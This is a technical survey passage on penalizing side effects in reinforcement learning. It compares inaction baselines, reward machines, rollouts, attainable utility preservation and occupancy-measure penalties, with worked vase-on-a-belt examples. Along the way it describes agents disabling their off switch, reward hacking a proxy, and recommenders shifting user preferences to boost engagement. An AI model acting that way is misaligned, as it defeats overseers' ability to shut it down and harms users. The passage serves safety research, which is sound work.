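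The method suits the belt machine well. If the agent waits beside the rescued vase late in an episode, it learns from that one step that waiting incurs a penalty of β at counts 2 and "3 or more" and no penalty at counts 0 and 1.

Another algorithm from Toro Icarte and colleagues suits the belt machine badly. It learns a separate policy for each move between machine states, and trains each policy only until the machine changes state. This makes sense when machine states represent stages of a task, such as having the coffee. They warn that even then it can settle on suboptimal behaviour, because each policy ignores whatever comes after its own stage. The belt machine changes state at each of the first three steps, so in those steps the agent would learn to maximize only its immediate reward.

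### Counting without limit

A regular expression is a pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetition, such as "any number of steps, then coffee, then any number of steps". According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express any reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. It can't express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a state, because that count can grow without limit and the machine has only finitely many states of its own to track it.

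This limit rarely matters for side-effect penalties, since a reward machine can always store a deterministic baseline run in a finite environment. It would matter if the deviation measure kept a running total. Suppose an endless belt serves sushi, the state does not record how many dishes people have eaten, and the penalty is the gap between that number and what it would have been under inaction. An agent that keeps taking dishes away can widen the gap forever. A machine could track the gap up to some maximum and apply the same penalty to any larger gap.

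### When chance decides the baseline outcome

A more serious problem is that the machine's state depends only on the agent's own history, which in a random environment may not determine what the baseline policy would have led to. Gaon and Brafman present this dependence as an advantage because the agent can always work out the value of the added variable without observing it.

Suppose a cushion at the end of the belt saves a falling vase with probability 0.4. An agent that lifts the vase off at the start never finds out whether the cushion would have saved it. Under the absolute difference, the penalty for holding the intact vase at t = 4 should be zero if the cushion would have worked and β if it would have failed. The agent's history is the same in both cases, so no reward machine that reads only this history can output the right penalty in both.

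The machine can output an average penalty instead. From t = 3 on, this is 0.6β per step for an intact vase and 0.4β for a broken one. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) support this approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* by proving that two machines have the same optimal policy if they output the same expected reward after every sequence of events. However, the averages have to be correct for each sequence of events, and an average for the time step alone may not be. If the real and baseline worlds share chance events, an agent that has done nothing is still in the baseline state and should receive no penalty. With the time-step average, its expected penalty is 0.48β per step, which it can reduce to 0.4β by smashing every vase that the cushion saves. The machine can avoid this by also recording whether the agent has ever departed from the baseline policy, and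 giving no penalty until it does. After that, it still has to use an average, and the penalty no longer reflects what would have happened in that particular run.

Alternatively, the machine can read events from a simulated baseline run as well as from the real one. Its state then records whether the simulated vase broke, so it can output the exact penalty for that run. This requires simulating the baseline during training, and also afterwards if the agent's policy uses the machine state. Krakovna and colleagues computed their baselines with an environment simulator in 2018, which is easy in a gridworld but much harder in a real kitchen.

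The reward machine stores a compressed version of the baseline run from the previous approach, and it can compress too much. A machine that records only whether the simulated vase is intact gives the correct penalty at every step. But the chance that the vase breaks at the next step depends on its position on the belt, which this machine does not record. So the pairs of environment state and machine state are not Markov, even though every reward is correct.

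The designer can also build the chance event into the reward machine. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) makes the machine's transitions random. In its example, a coffee machine has a 10% chance of having malfunctioned, in which case the office rejects the coffee. A probabilistic reward machine for the belt would move from a count of 2 to "baseline vase broken" with probability 0.6 and to "baseline vase saved" with probability 0.4, and then stay there. The designer needs only these probabilities, not a full simulator. But the machine's outcome is sampled separately from the real one, so an agent that leaves the vase alone may see it break while the machine records it as saved. The agent also needs to observe the machine state or infer it from the penalties it receives.

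### Learning the machine from experience

All of this assumes that a designer writes the machine. In other work, the agent learns it from traces, which are records of past steps and rewards. Someone who can compute a side-effect penalty already knows what it depends on, so learning is less useful here than for an unknown reward. Learning could still find a smaller machine than a person would write.

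Gaon and Brafman tried two standard methods. One arranges all the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose rewards don't conflict. The other, L*, selects histories, finds the reward each would earn, and builds a candidate machine once it has enough results. The agent has to act out each selected history to find its reward, which is hard in a random environment because the same actions may produce a different history. Gaon and Brafman's agent keeps retrying, in practice up to a set number of attempts. They prove that learning with L* reaches an optimal policy in the limit if the reward is a regular function of the history and the agent keeps trying every action. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it can plan the actions most likely to produce the history it needs.

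These methods could recover the belt machine, but they assume that the same history always earns the same reward. With the cushion, the reward can vary if each charge comes from a single baseline run. Corazza and colleagues designed stochastic reward machines for noisy rewards. The machine's transitions are deterministic, but each output is a probability distribution over rewards. Their learning algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards lie within a known distance of every observed reward. They tested it on a mining task in which the price of ore varies at random. It found an optimal policy, while an earlier method kept inferring larger machines to fit the noise and ran out of time.

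Their guarantee would not cover the cushion. It requires any two reward distributions to have the same mean if both fit into an interval as wide as the widest distribution. From t = 3 on, the penalties for an intact vase and for a broken one both range from 0 to β, but their means are 0.6β and 0.4β. A stochastic reward machine also draws a new reward at each step, whereas a vase that breaks under the baseline policy stays broken. An agent that remembers its first penalty could therefore predict all the later ones, but the machine cannot represent this dependence. Stochastic reward machines thus help a designer who needs only the average penalties and can calculate them without learning.

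*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) deals with environments that the agent sees only in part. In these environments, history can affect what happens next as well as the reward. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) also distinguishes these two effects. In Wu and colleagues' example, an agent must fetch a key, visit a locked room and then sit on a sofa. The smallest machine that predicts the rewards records only whether the agent has visited the room, not whether it has the key, so the agent can't tell whether the door will open. Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second automaton, called a transition machine, that predicts the next observation.

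Their method took 3.9 seconds on a 4×4 grid, where Hyde and Santos's method took about 5,500 seconds. On a 25×25 grid, it found a seven-state transition machine and a two-state reward machine, and Q-learning with both converged to an optimal policy. Adding a second machine applies directly to the over-compressed baseline run, which also predicts rewards correctly but transitions badly.

The method works only in deterministic environments, where a designer could instead record one episode of inaction. It also gets much of its speed from ignoring steps in which nothing happens, on the assumption that they don't change the machine's state. When Wu and colleagues turned this shortcut off, learning took about 16 times as long with plenty of data and did not finish with less data. A belt machine could not use the shortcut because it advances when nothing happens.

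*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write reward machines from descriptions in ordinary English. The generated machine was equivalent to the expert's version in 114 of 120 runs, though the experiments on learning policies used machines written by experts. A second model, which can interpret images, acts as the labelling function. A task description rarely mentions when an untouched vase would fall, so the language model would also need a description of the belt. Even then, it would only save the designer from writing the machine.

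Because the image model makes mistakes, the agent that Parac and colleagues trained keeps a probability for each machine state. On a task of opening a drawer and a window, its success rate was 0.98, compared with 0.59 when it trusted every label. Keeping probabilities could in principle help with an uncertain baseline too, but images of the real room can't show what would have happened under the baseline to a vase that the agent has already moved. The image model would have to label images from a simulated baseline run, and the agent could be penalized for a side effect that never happened because of a single misread frame. A simulator that can draw those images normally has the baseline state in memory, so the designer could read the events from there, unless the simulator is a learned model that produces only images.

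## Comparing with inaction over a single step

A simulated baseline run and a reward machine both keep track of a world that may have been drifting away from the real one since the episode began. The stepwise inaction baseline makes this tracking unnecessary, because the comparison starts afresh at every step. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. In a deterministic environment, an agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in z receives

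r(s, a) − β · d(z; I(s))

The formula contains only the latest state, action and next state, so the reward is Markov and ordinary Q-learning can optimize it. In the earlier example of 1,000 environment states and 20 steps, the agent's table covers 1,000 states, compared with 4,000 for the four-state machine and 20,000 for the full clock.

### Arguments for starting afresh

Doing nothing incurs no penalty in any state, since z then equals I(s) and the deviation is zero. As long as the deviation measure is never negative, standing still is therefore optimal for an agent with no task reward, whatever it did before. The initial inaction baseline guarantees this only for an agent that has stood still from the start. Under that baseline with the absolute difference, standing still after a rescue on the belt eventually incurs a penalty of β per step, which makes smashing the vase attractive.

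Krakovna and colleagues add that the penalty for each change applies once, in the same step as any reward for it. This also makes β easier to choose. Under initial inaction, an agent that rescues the vase and then leaves it alone receives a total penalty of 3β in the five-step episode and would receive 18β in a twenty-step one, so a β small enough to make the rescue worthwhile in a short episode may be too large in a long one.

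Turner and colleagues give a more philosophical reason, which is that each baseline rests on an assumption about what in the environment already serves people's aims. For the starting-state baseline it is the initial arrangement, and for initial inaction it is the processes under way at the start. The stepwise baseline also allows for processes that keep adjusting to the agent, as people do. If the agent moves a chair and somebody sits on it, the agent may have a reason to put the chair back under initial inaction, whereas under the stepwise baseline the seated person is part of the default. Naiff and Goel likewise warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it.

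Later papers also use the one-step comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because inaction incurs no penalty and no action is penalized repeatedly. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses it in its definition of side effects for agents that can alter things like ledgers, databases and legal commitments. Under this definition, an action has side effects if it changes the probabilities of the next state of these things, compared with a no-op, and the agent cannot freely and quickly reverse the change.

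### Why the reward is Markov although the baseline follows the agent

As the reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, the stepwise baseline depends on the agent's policy because it follows that policy up to the last step. It still gives a Markov reward, while a baseline independent of the policy does not, which may seem odd.

The explanation is that the agent's policy affects only the state s from which the comparison starts, and the agent can observe s. Given s, the earlier steps make no further difference. Averaging over next states gives the expected charge

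c(s, a) = Σ p(z | s, a) · d(z; I(s))

This penalty is a single number for each state and action, and it does not depend on the time or the policy. The policy affects how often the agent incurs the penalty, but this is harmless, just as a policy can affect how often an agent reaches a door without changing the reward for reaching it. With initial inaction, the agent cannot influence the baseline state, but it cannot tell from its own state what the baseline state is.

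### Inaction rollouts

The simple one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase dropped from a tall building. Suppose the vase takes ten steps to land, and the deviation measure records only whether it is intact. One step after the drop, the vase is in the air in the real world and still in the agent's hand in the baseline, but it is intact in both. In every later comparison, the vase is already falling in both worlds, so the agent is never penalized.

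Inaction rollouts correct this. When the agent drops the vase, it runs one rollout from the real state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized ten steps before the vase actually breaks.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. This is simple, but it can miss effects that come after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare averages over the whole rollout in their 2018 paper. Let V(s) be any quantity that the deviation measure compares, such as the reachability of some state. Its rollout value is

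RV(s) = (1 − γ) [ V(s) + γV(I(s)) + γ²V(I(I(s))) + … ]

The weights add up to 1. The deviation measure then uses RV wherever it previously used V. In a deterministic environment, the agent can compute the sum recursively:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) V(s) + γ RV(I(s))

(In the paper, this recursion has a misplaced bracket, but the form here follows from the paper's sum.) The recursion is a Bellman equation for an agent with no choices to make, so a learner can store one rollout value per state instead of simulating a rollout at every step. If nothing in the environment moves by itself, I(s) = s and the rollout value is V(s).

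In the falling vase example, let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks. The rollout value is 1 with the vase in hand and 1 − γ¹⁰ with it in the air, so the penalty for dropping it is γ¹⁰, which is 0.90 if γ = 0.99 but only 0.35 if γ = 0.9. A designer who wants slow-acting damage to count nearly in full needs a discount factor close to 1.

Rollouts also assume that the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that if the agent jumps in such a rollout, it cannot plan its landing, so the penalty treats every jump as a fall. They suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. That would be more realistic, but the penalty for the same state and action would then change whenever the policy did, which would give up the main advantage of the stepwise baseline.

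Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps and compares it with τ steps of inaction. This amounts to an initial inaction baseline that starts at the current step and lasts τ steps. The agent can offset its effects within that window, and effects that appear after the window are not penalized. If the agent is penalized at each step of the plan, it must also remember how the world would have developed under inaction since the window opened, so it again needs extra memory, though less of it.

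### The belt with a single charge

If left untouched, the vase on the belt is intact through t = 2 and broken from t = 3 on. If the agent lifts it off with its first move, then in the rollout from the real state at t = 1, the vase stays intact forever and the rollout value is 1. In the rollout from the baseline state, the vase is intact for only two steps, so the rollout value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². The absolute difference is γ², or 0.81 with γ = 0.9. From then on, waiting incurs no penalty because it matches the baseline exactly.

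The table compares this penalty with the one under initial inaction. Both are in units of β and use the absolute difference. In the last two rows, the agent smashes the rescued vase on its fourth move.

| Baseline and behaviour | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction, lift and wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, lift and wait | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
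| Initial inaction, lift and later smash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, lift and later smash | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Smashing the vase saves the agent money under initial inaction and costs it a second charge under the stepwise baseline. The first charge is never refunded, which removes the incentive to offset. (It also removes the incentive for useful repairs, such as closing a door that the agent had to open.)

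The agent also has no reason to hurry or delay. The penalty is 0.9 for lifting the vase with the second move and 1 for lifting it with the third, but these penalties come one and two steps later, so both have a discounted value of 0.81 at the first step. This is 1 − γ times the total discounted penalty an agent would incur under initial inaction if it lifted the vase and left it alone in an episode that never ended. The rollout counts all of those penalties in advance.

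Without rollouts, the agent would receive no penalty for rescuing the vase by lifting it with its first or second move, but a penalty of 1 for lifting it with its third. With the truncated difference, it receives no penalty in any of these cases.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, makes the one-step comparison with Q-values. The agent learns a table Qᵢ for each of the n auxiliary rewards. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

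PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

with the sum over all n tables. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the current state and the environment is deterministic, each term equals γ | Vᵢ(z) − Vᵢ(I(s)) |, so this is the attainable utility measure up to a constant factor. But the agent never has to work out what I(s) is. The value of doing nothing is an entry in a table that it already keeps.

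The size of Q-values is arbitrary, since doubling a reward doubles them without changing the best policy. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scaling term:

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward and λ has the same role as β. When an action ends the episode, all its auxiliary values are zero, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the scaling makes the deduction from R exactly λ. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the net reward is 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 will never reach it, whichever auxiliary rewards the designer drew.

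This scaling cancels the effect of multiplying every auxiliary reward by a positive constant, but not the effect of adding a positive constant b. In a task that never ends, adding b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to each Q-value. This cancels out in PENALTY but increases SCALE, so the agent receives a smaller scaled penalty for the same action. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty of some mild reference action, which avoids this problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) drop the scaling term and divide by the number of auxiliary rewards.

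### Learning the penalty alongside the task

The original algorithm learns the auxiliary tables and the main table together. Each step works as follows.

1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes z.
2. For each auxiliary reward i, it moves Qᵢ(s, a) towards Rᵢ(s, a) + γ max Qᵢ(z, b).
3. It computes R_AUP(s, a) from the current auxiliary tables.
4. It moves its main estimate Q(s, a) towards R_AUP(s, a) + γ max Q(z, b).

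One step of experience can update all the tables because Q-learning can learn the values of one policy while the agent follows another. The agent still has to try every action in every state, including doing nothing.

During training, the same action in the same state gets different penalties at different times because the auxiliary tables keep changing. The reward conflict on the belt is similar, but here the differences shrink to zero. Each auxiliary reward is an ordinary Markov reward, so each table Qᵢ converges by Watkins and Dayan's theorem. Once every entry is within ε/(2n) of its limit, PENALTY is within ε of its limit, since it contains 2n estimates. SCALE also converges, and as long as it stays above zero, so does the penalized reward. The main table then converges too, because an error of at most δ in each reward changes a discounted total by at most δ/(1 − γ).

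With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, that last bound allows an error of 0.001 in every reward to shift a value by 0.25. Their agents explored at random for 4,000 episodes before they began to favour actions with high estimates. In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues instead trained the auxiliary values first and then froze them, which made any remaining error permanent. During the main training, the penalty for each state and action changed only through its weight λ, which they raised steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

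Q-values include expected future reward, so the single-step version detects some delayed effects without rollouts. If nobody can catch a falling vase, dropping it lowers the value of every auxiliary reward for keeping it whole at once. But Qᵢ(s, ∅) assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues auxiliary reward i as well as possible. On the belt, an agent that skips its first move can still rescue the vase with its second. An auxiliary reward for an intact vase therefore has the same value whether the agent lifts the vase now or waits a step, so lifting it early incurs no penalty.

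This is harmless when the agent might break a vase, but not when it might disable its off switch. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next and earn an auxiliary reward for staying on. They calculate that the penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor. To fix this, they compare the auxiliary values after several further steps of inaction, both in the world where the agent acted and in the one where it did not. In their gridworld test, the agent with these rollouts left the switch alone, while the agent with the single-step comparison disabled it at the usual settings.

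### What each version requires

Beyond the values that its deviation measure uses, an agent needs different knowledge for each version.

| Version | Knowledge of the environment | Delayed effects that count |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of states | Outcome of one step of inaction | Those already visible in the deviation measure |
| Comparison of states with rollouts | Outcome of inaction, applied repeatedly | All, with less weight the later they come |
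| Attainable utility, single step | None beyond the learned Q-values | Those the agent could no longer prevent |
| Attainable utility with rollouts | Outcome of inaction over the length of the rollout | Those within the rollout, and later ones the agent could no longer prevent |

A model of inaction is much less demanding than a full model of the environment, as Krakovna pointed out in reply to Flo, a commenter on the 2020 forum post about baselines. An inaction rollout requires predicting only what the no-op action does in each state, whereas simulating the agent's whole policy requires predicting what every action does. In the future task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the no-op's outcome from the agent's own experience and assumed that the no-op would change nothing in states where the agent had not yet tried it. The results were similar to those with an exact model.

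Every version needs an action that counts as doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues (2020) note that some environments have none. They also suggest that an agent could simplify the learning by estimating the difference between Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) directly, since the penalty doesn't use the two values separately.

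## Sampling the baseline or comparing whole rollouts

The stepwise baseline gives a Markov reward by changing what the penalty compares. Krakovna, who posts on forums as Vika, wanted a Markov reward while keeping the initial inaction baseline, because that baseline lets an agent undo its own unwanted effects, such as a door left open. In July 2020 she briefly proposed two options: sample a single baseline state from the inaction rollout, or apply a single penalty at the start of the episode by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. In the belt example, only the second option preserves the comparison with inaction.

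### One sampled baseline state

Suppose the designer draws the baseline state uniformly from the T time points of the inaction rollout and uses it for the whole episode. If the agent cannot see the draw, the average charge for being in state s is

D(s) = (1/T) Σ d(s; s′ₖ)

with the sum over time points k. This depends only on s, so the average reward is Markov. But the charge is now the same whenever the agent is in s, although the baseline world changes with time.

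On the belt, an untouched vase is intact at three of the six time points, so the sampled vase is intact with probability ½. The table, calculated from the definitions, gives the expected total penalty over all six points, in units of β.

| What happens to the vase | Sampled state, absolute | Sampled state, truncated | Initial inaction, absolute | Initial inaction, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
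| Nobody acts | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent lifts it off and waits | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The agent breaks it at once | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

With the absolute difference, an intact vase and a broken one both add ½ to the penalty per time point, so the total is 3 whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore no longer discourages breaking the vase or interfering. With the truncated difference, only a broken vase adds to the penalty. Seizing the vase then lowers the penalty by 1.5 for an agent with no task reward, which encourages the interference that the inaction baseline was supposed to prevent.

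The three-way tie depends on the vase being intact for exactly half the episode. Let p be the probability that the sampled vase is intact. Under the absolute difference, the penalty is 6(1 − p) for rescuing the vase, 1 + 4p for breaking it at once, and 3 for doing nothing, whatever the value of p. Rescuing the vase has the lowest penalty if p is above ½, and breaking it at once has the lowest if p is below ½, so doing nothing is never the only best choice. In an episode with twenty time points, p falls to 0.15, and the penalty is 3.7 for breaking the vase at once and 5.1 for doing nothing.

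Showing the agent the sampled state does not help. If the penalty is the absolute difference, the agent would seize the vase in episodes where the sampled vase is intact and smash it in the others. The proposal is safe only if the baseline world stays the same throughout, and then the starting-state baseline works just as well.

### One penalty for a whole rollout

Flo objected that the single penalty depends on the agent's whole policy. Krakovna replied that the designer can sample instead of averaging over all possible rollouts. The designer would choose a random integer N, run the agent's policy and the inaction policy for N steps each, and compare the two resulting states. She acknowledged that this requires a complete model of the environment and suggested that designers without one use the sampled baseline state, which is the version that fails on the belt.

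Sampling the length does keep the original penalty. If N is equally likely to be any of T time points, the expected charge is

E[ d(s_N; s′_N) ] = (1/T) Σ E[ d(sₜ; s′ₜ) ]

with the sum over t. On the belt this is one sixth of the initial inaction total. With the absolute difference, doing nothing costs 0, breaking the vase at once costs ⅓ and rescuing it costs ½, in the same order as before.

The formula also resolves part of Flo's objection. The expected penalty depends on the whole policy, as any expected return does, but here it is a sum of ordinary penalties, one per time point. A designer could apply each penalty at its own step and use Q-learning, provided the agent has a clock or can see the baseline state. The agent would still need that extra information with the single penalty.

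Applying the whole penalty at the start creates another difficulty for Q-learning. The values of later states then contain only task reward, so from the second step on the agent plans as if there were no penalty. Policy gradient methods avoid this. They adjust the parameters of the policy directly, in the direction

E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where G is the total reward of the rollout, including the penalty, and the sum runs over its steps. A high penalty makes every action in that rollout less likely, whenever the penalty arrives. The estimate is noisy because one number has to serve for all the actions.

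The actions in this formula must come from the rollout that produced the penalty. A penalty from a separate simulated rollout of the agent's policy gives no information about which actions in the real episode were harmful. But the real episode is itself a rollout of the agent's policy, so a learner that waits until the episode ends can use it and needs to simulate only inaction. A complete model is therefore necessary only for applying the penalty in advance.

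### Pairs of outcomes and distributions of outcomes

In a random environment, a designer can compare individual rollouts of the agent's policy and the baseline policy, or compare the distributions of outcomes the two policies produce. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin during the episode, and neither policy affects it. If the designer samples one rollout of each policy independently, the coin results differ half the time, so a penalty of 1 per mismatch averages ½ even though the agent did not affect the coin. Using the same chance events in both rollouts would avoid this. Comparing distributions also gives a penalty of zero, because the coin has the same distribution under both policies.

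Let μ(s) be the probability that the agent's rollout ends in s, and μ′(s′) the probability that the baseline rollout ends in s′. The expected distance between independent pairs is

Σ μ(s) · μ′(s′) · d(s; s′)

with the sum over both states. The baseline policy fixes μ′, so this is just the average of a fixed charge for each final state s, which makes it an ordinary reward on state and time. A distance between distributions has no such fixed charge. One example is the total variation distance,

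½ Σ | μ(s) − μ′(s) |

If the agent can now set the coin itself, a policy that always sets heads is at distance ½ from the fair coin, as is one that always sets tails. Choosing between them at random gives a distance of 0. An ordinary reward would give the random choice the average of the two penalties, ½. So when the penalty is a distance between distributions, the best policy may have to be random. The agent can also decide every outcome itself without penalty, as long as it produces each outcome as often as the baseline would.

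Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version of this gap. They compare two calculations: averaging the state frequencies of many runs and then applying a function, or applying the function to each run's frequencies and then averaging the results. The two are equal if the function is linear. If it is convex, as distances usually are, the second is at least as large as the first. In one example, the agent moves from a starting state to one of two other states with equal probability and stays there, and the cost is the sum of the squared discounted frequencies of the three states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cost is 0.415 for the average frequencies but 0.82 for any single run.

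This matters for side effects because a household has one vase, and its owner lives with the result of a single run rather than the average over many. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) notes that the best policy for a single run can differ from the best for the average, and presents a method that searches for the single-run policy by planning during the run.

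### Optimizing a distance between distributions

Research on such objectives usually compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

An ordinary expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by reward. In "general utility" reinforcement learning, the objective can be any function of them. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the example of a task reward minus a divergence from an expert's occupancy measure. If a baseline policy replaces the expert, the divergence term has the form of a side-effect penalty.

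Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy with memory there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, under conditions that always hold with discounting. If the penalty compares occupancy measures, the agent therefore needs no clock, reward machine or simulated baseline state to do as well as possible.

The disadvantage is that policies with the same occupancy measure can behave very differently within an episode. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, one policy repeats an action exactly n times and then stops, while another stops at a random time but makes the same average number of discounted visits.

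A worse failure is possible in the belt example. Suppose the designer records only how often the vase is intact, without discounting. Under inaction, it is intact at three of the six time points. An agent that rescues the vase in 40% of episodes and smashes it immediately in the other 60% produces the same average, since 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. The penalty is zero, although the agent interferes with the vase in every episode. Recording the vase's position as well would distinguish this agent from inaction, so the penalty's ability to detect interference depends on how much detail the compared states contain.

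Q-learning cannot optimize these objectives directly. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) points out that the Bellman equation fails and that the value function is not well defined. In the coin example, let h be the probability that the agent sets heads, and let the penalty be (h − ½)². If h is 0.8, a small increase in h raises the penalty at a rate of 0.6, so the learner could penalize heads by 0.6 more than tails. A learner that fully optimizes this reward will always set tails. At h = 0, tails has the higher penalty, so the learner switches to always setting heads. It alternates between the two forever, whereas small steps would bring h to ½.

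Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, show that common policy gradient methods such as PPO, which already take small steps, can handle a smooth nonlinear objective by using its derivative at the current policy as a temporary reward and recomputing it after each step. They argue that the nonlinearity doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder for neural networks, since training them already involves searching for a local optimum. If the objective is a concave function of the occupancy measure, such as a linear task reward minus a convex distance, other methods treat the problem as a game in which one player repeatedly chooses the reward and the other learns a policy for it.

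### Recommendations compared with a random feed

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies a whole-rollout comparison to systems that choose what people see online, where the side effect is a change in users' preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement can increase it by making users easier to satisfy.

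Doing nothing is hardly an option for a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues use two other baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which is a starting-state baseline. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that shows random content. Let xₜ be the item the user chooses, uₜ their actual preferences and u′ₜ their baseline preferences, all written as vectors, so that the product xₜ · uₜ measures engagement. The distance is

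Σ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · u′ₜ ]

The penalty is large if people enjoy what they choose but would not have enjoyed it with their baseline preferences. It is a simple difference, but the baseline still matters because u′ₜ is multiplied by an item that depends on the recommender's actions.

The distance is a sum over steps, so it can be part of an ordinary reward. In the experiments, the penalized recommender maximized the sum of three scores for each chosen item: engagement under current preferences, under initial preferences and under random-feed preferences. This is equivalent to maximizing engagement under current preferences minus one third of each distance. The recommender had a memory of past interactions, and Carroll and colleagues also gave it estimates of the user's initial, current and random-feed preferences to speed up learning.

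Nobody can observe what a real user would have preferred after a different feed, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how preferences change, using 7,500 recorded interactions of ten steps each. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the predictions. Each user's preferences were a point on a circle. Users made more predictable choices when their preferences fell in either of two regions of the circle, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift preferences there.

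The table shows total scores over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Engagement, current preferences | Engagement, initial preferences | Engagement, random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
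| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it did so by showing people things their earlier selves would not have liked. The penalty reversed this tendency but reduced engagement by about 30%. As expected, the penalized long-term recommender has the highest sum, because it was trained to maximize that sum.

A more demanding test used only the learned user model for training. The penalized recommender then scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. But the learned model overestimated how well harmful recommenders would do. For the unpenalized long-term recommender in the table, it estimated engagement under random-feed preferences at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation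 so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real preferences may change in more complex ways.

The coin problem also appears here in a mild form. A recommender that showed random content would still be a positive distance from the random-feed baseline, because people's choices fit their actual preferences better than they fit the preferences of an independently simulated version of themselves.

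### Staying near a reference policy's occupancy measure

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) directly penalize a distance between distributions. They aim to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given (the proxy) but badly on what the designer wanted (the true reward). They assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but not when a self-driving car blocks an on-ramp so that highway traffic can go faster.

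Their objective is the proxy return minus λ√χ², where

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. They prove that if λ equals the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy times √(1 − r²), any policy that scores higher on this objective than the reference policy also has a higher true return. Under the reference policy, the part of the standardized proxy that the true reward does not explain has variance 1 − r². The divergence limits how far the agent can exploit that part by changing where it goes.

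The training procedure repeats five steps.

1. Collect rollouts from the current policy and from the reference policy.
2. Train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell their states and actions apart. If it does this perfectly, its output D(s, a) is the logarithm of μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a).
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(D) − 1 over the agent's rollouts.
4. Subtract λ · exp(D) / √χ² from the proxy reward of each step.
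5. Update the policy with PPO.

Step 4 uses the derivative of the penalty as a temporary reward, as in Milosevic and Scherf's general method.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with penalties on the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The table shows the median true return over five training runs for the best version and weight of each kind of penalty. Traffic and glucose returns are in thousands.

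| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action penalty | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
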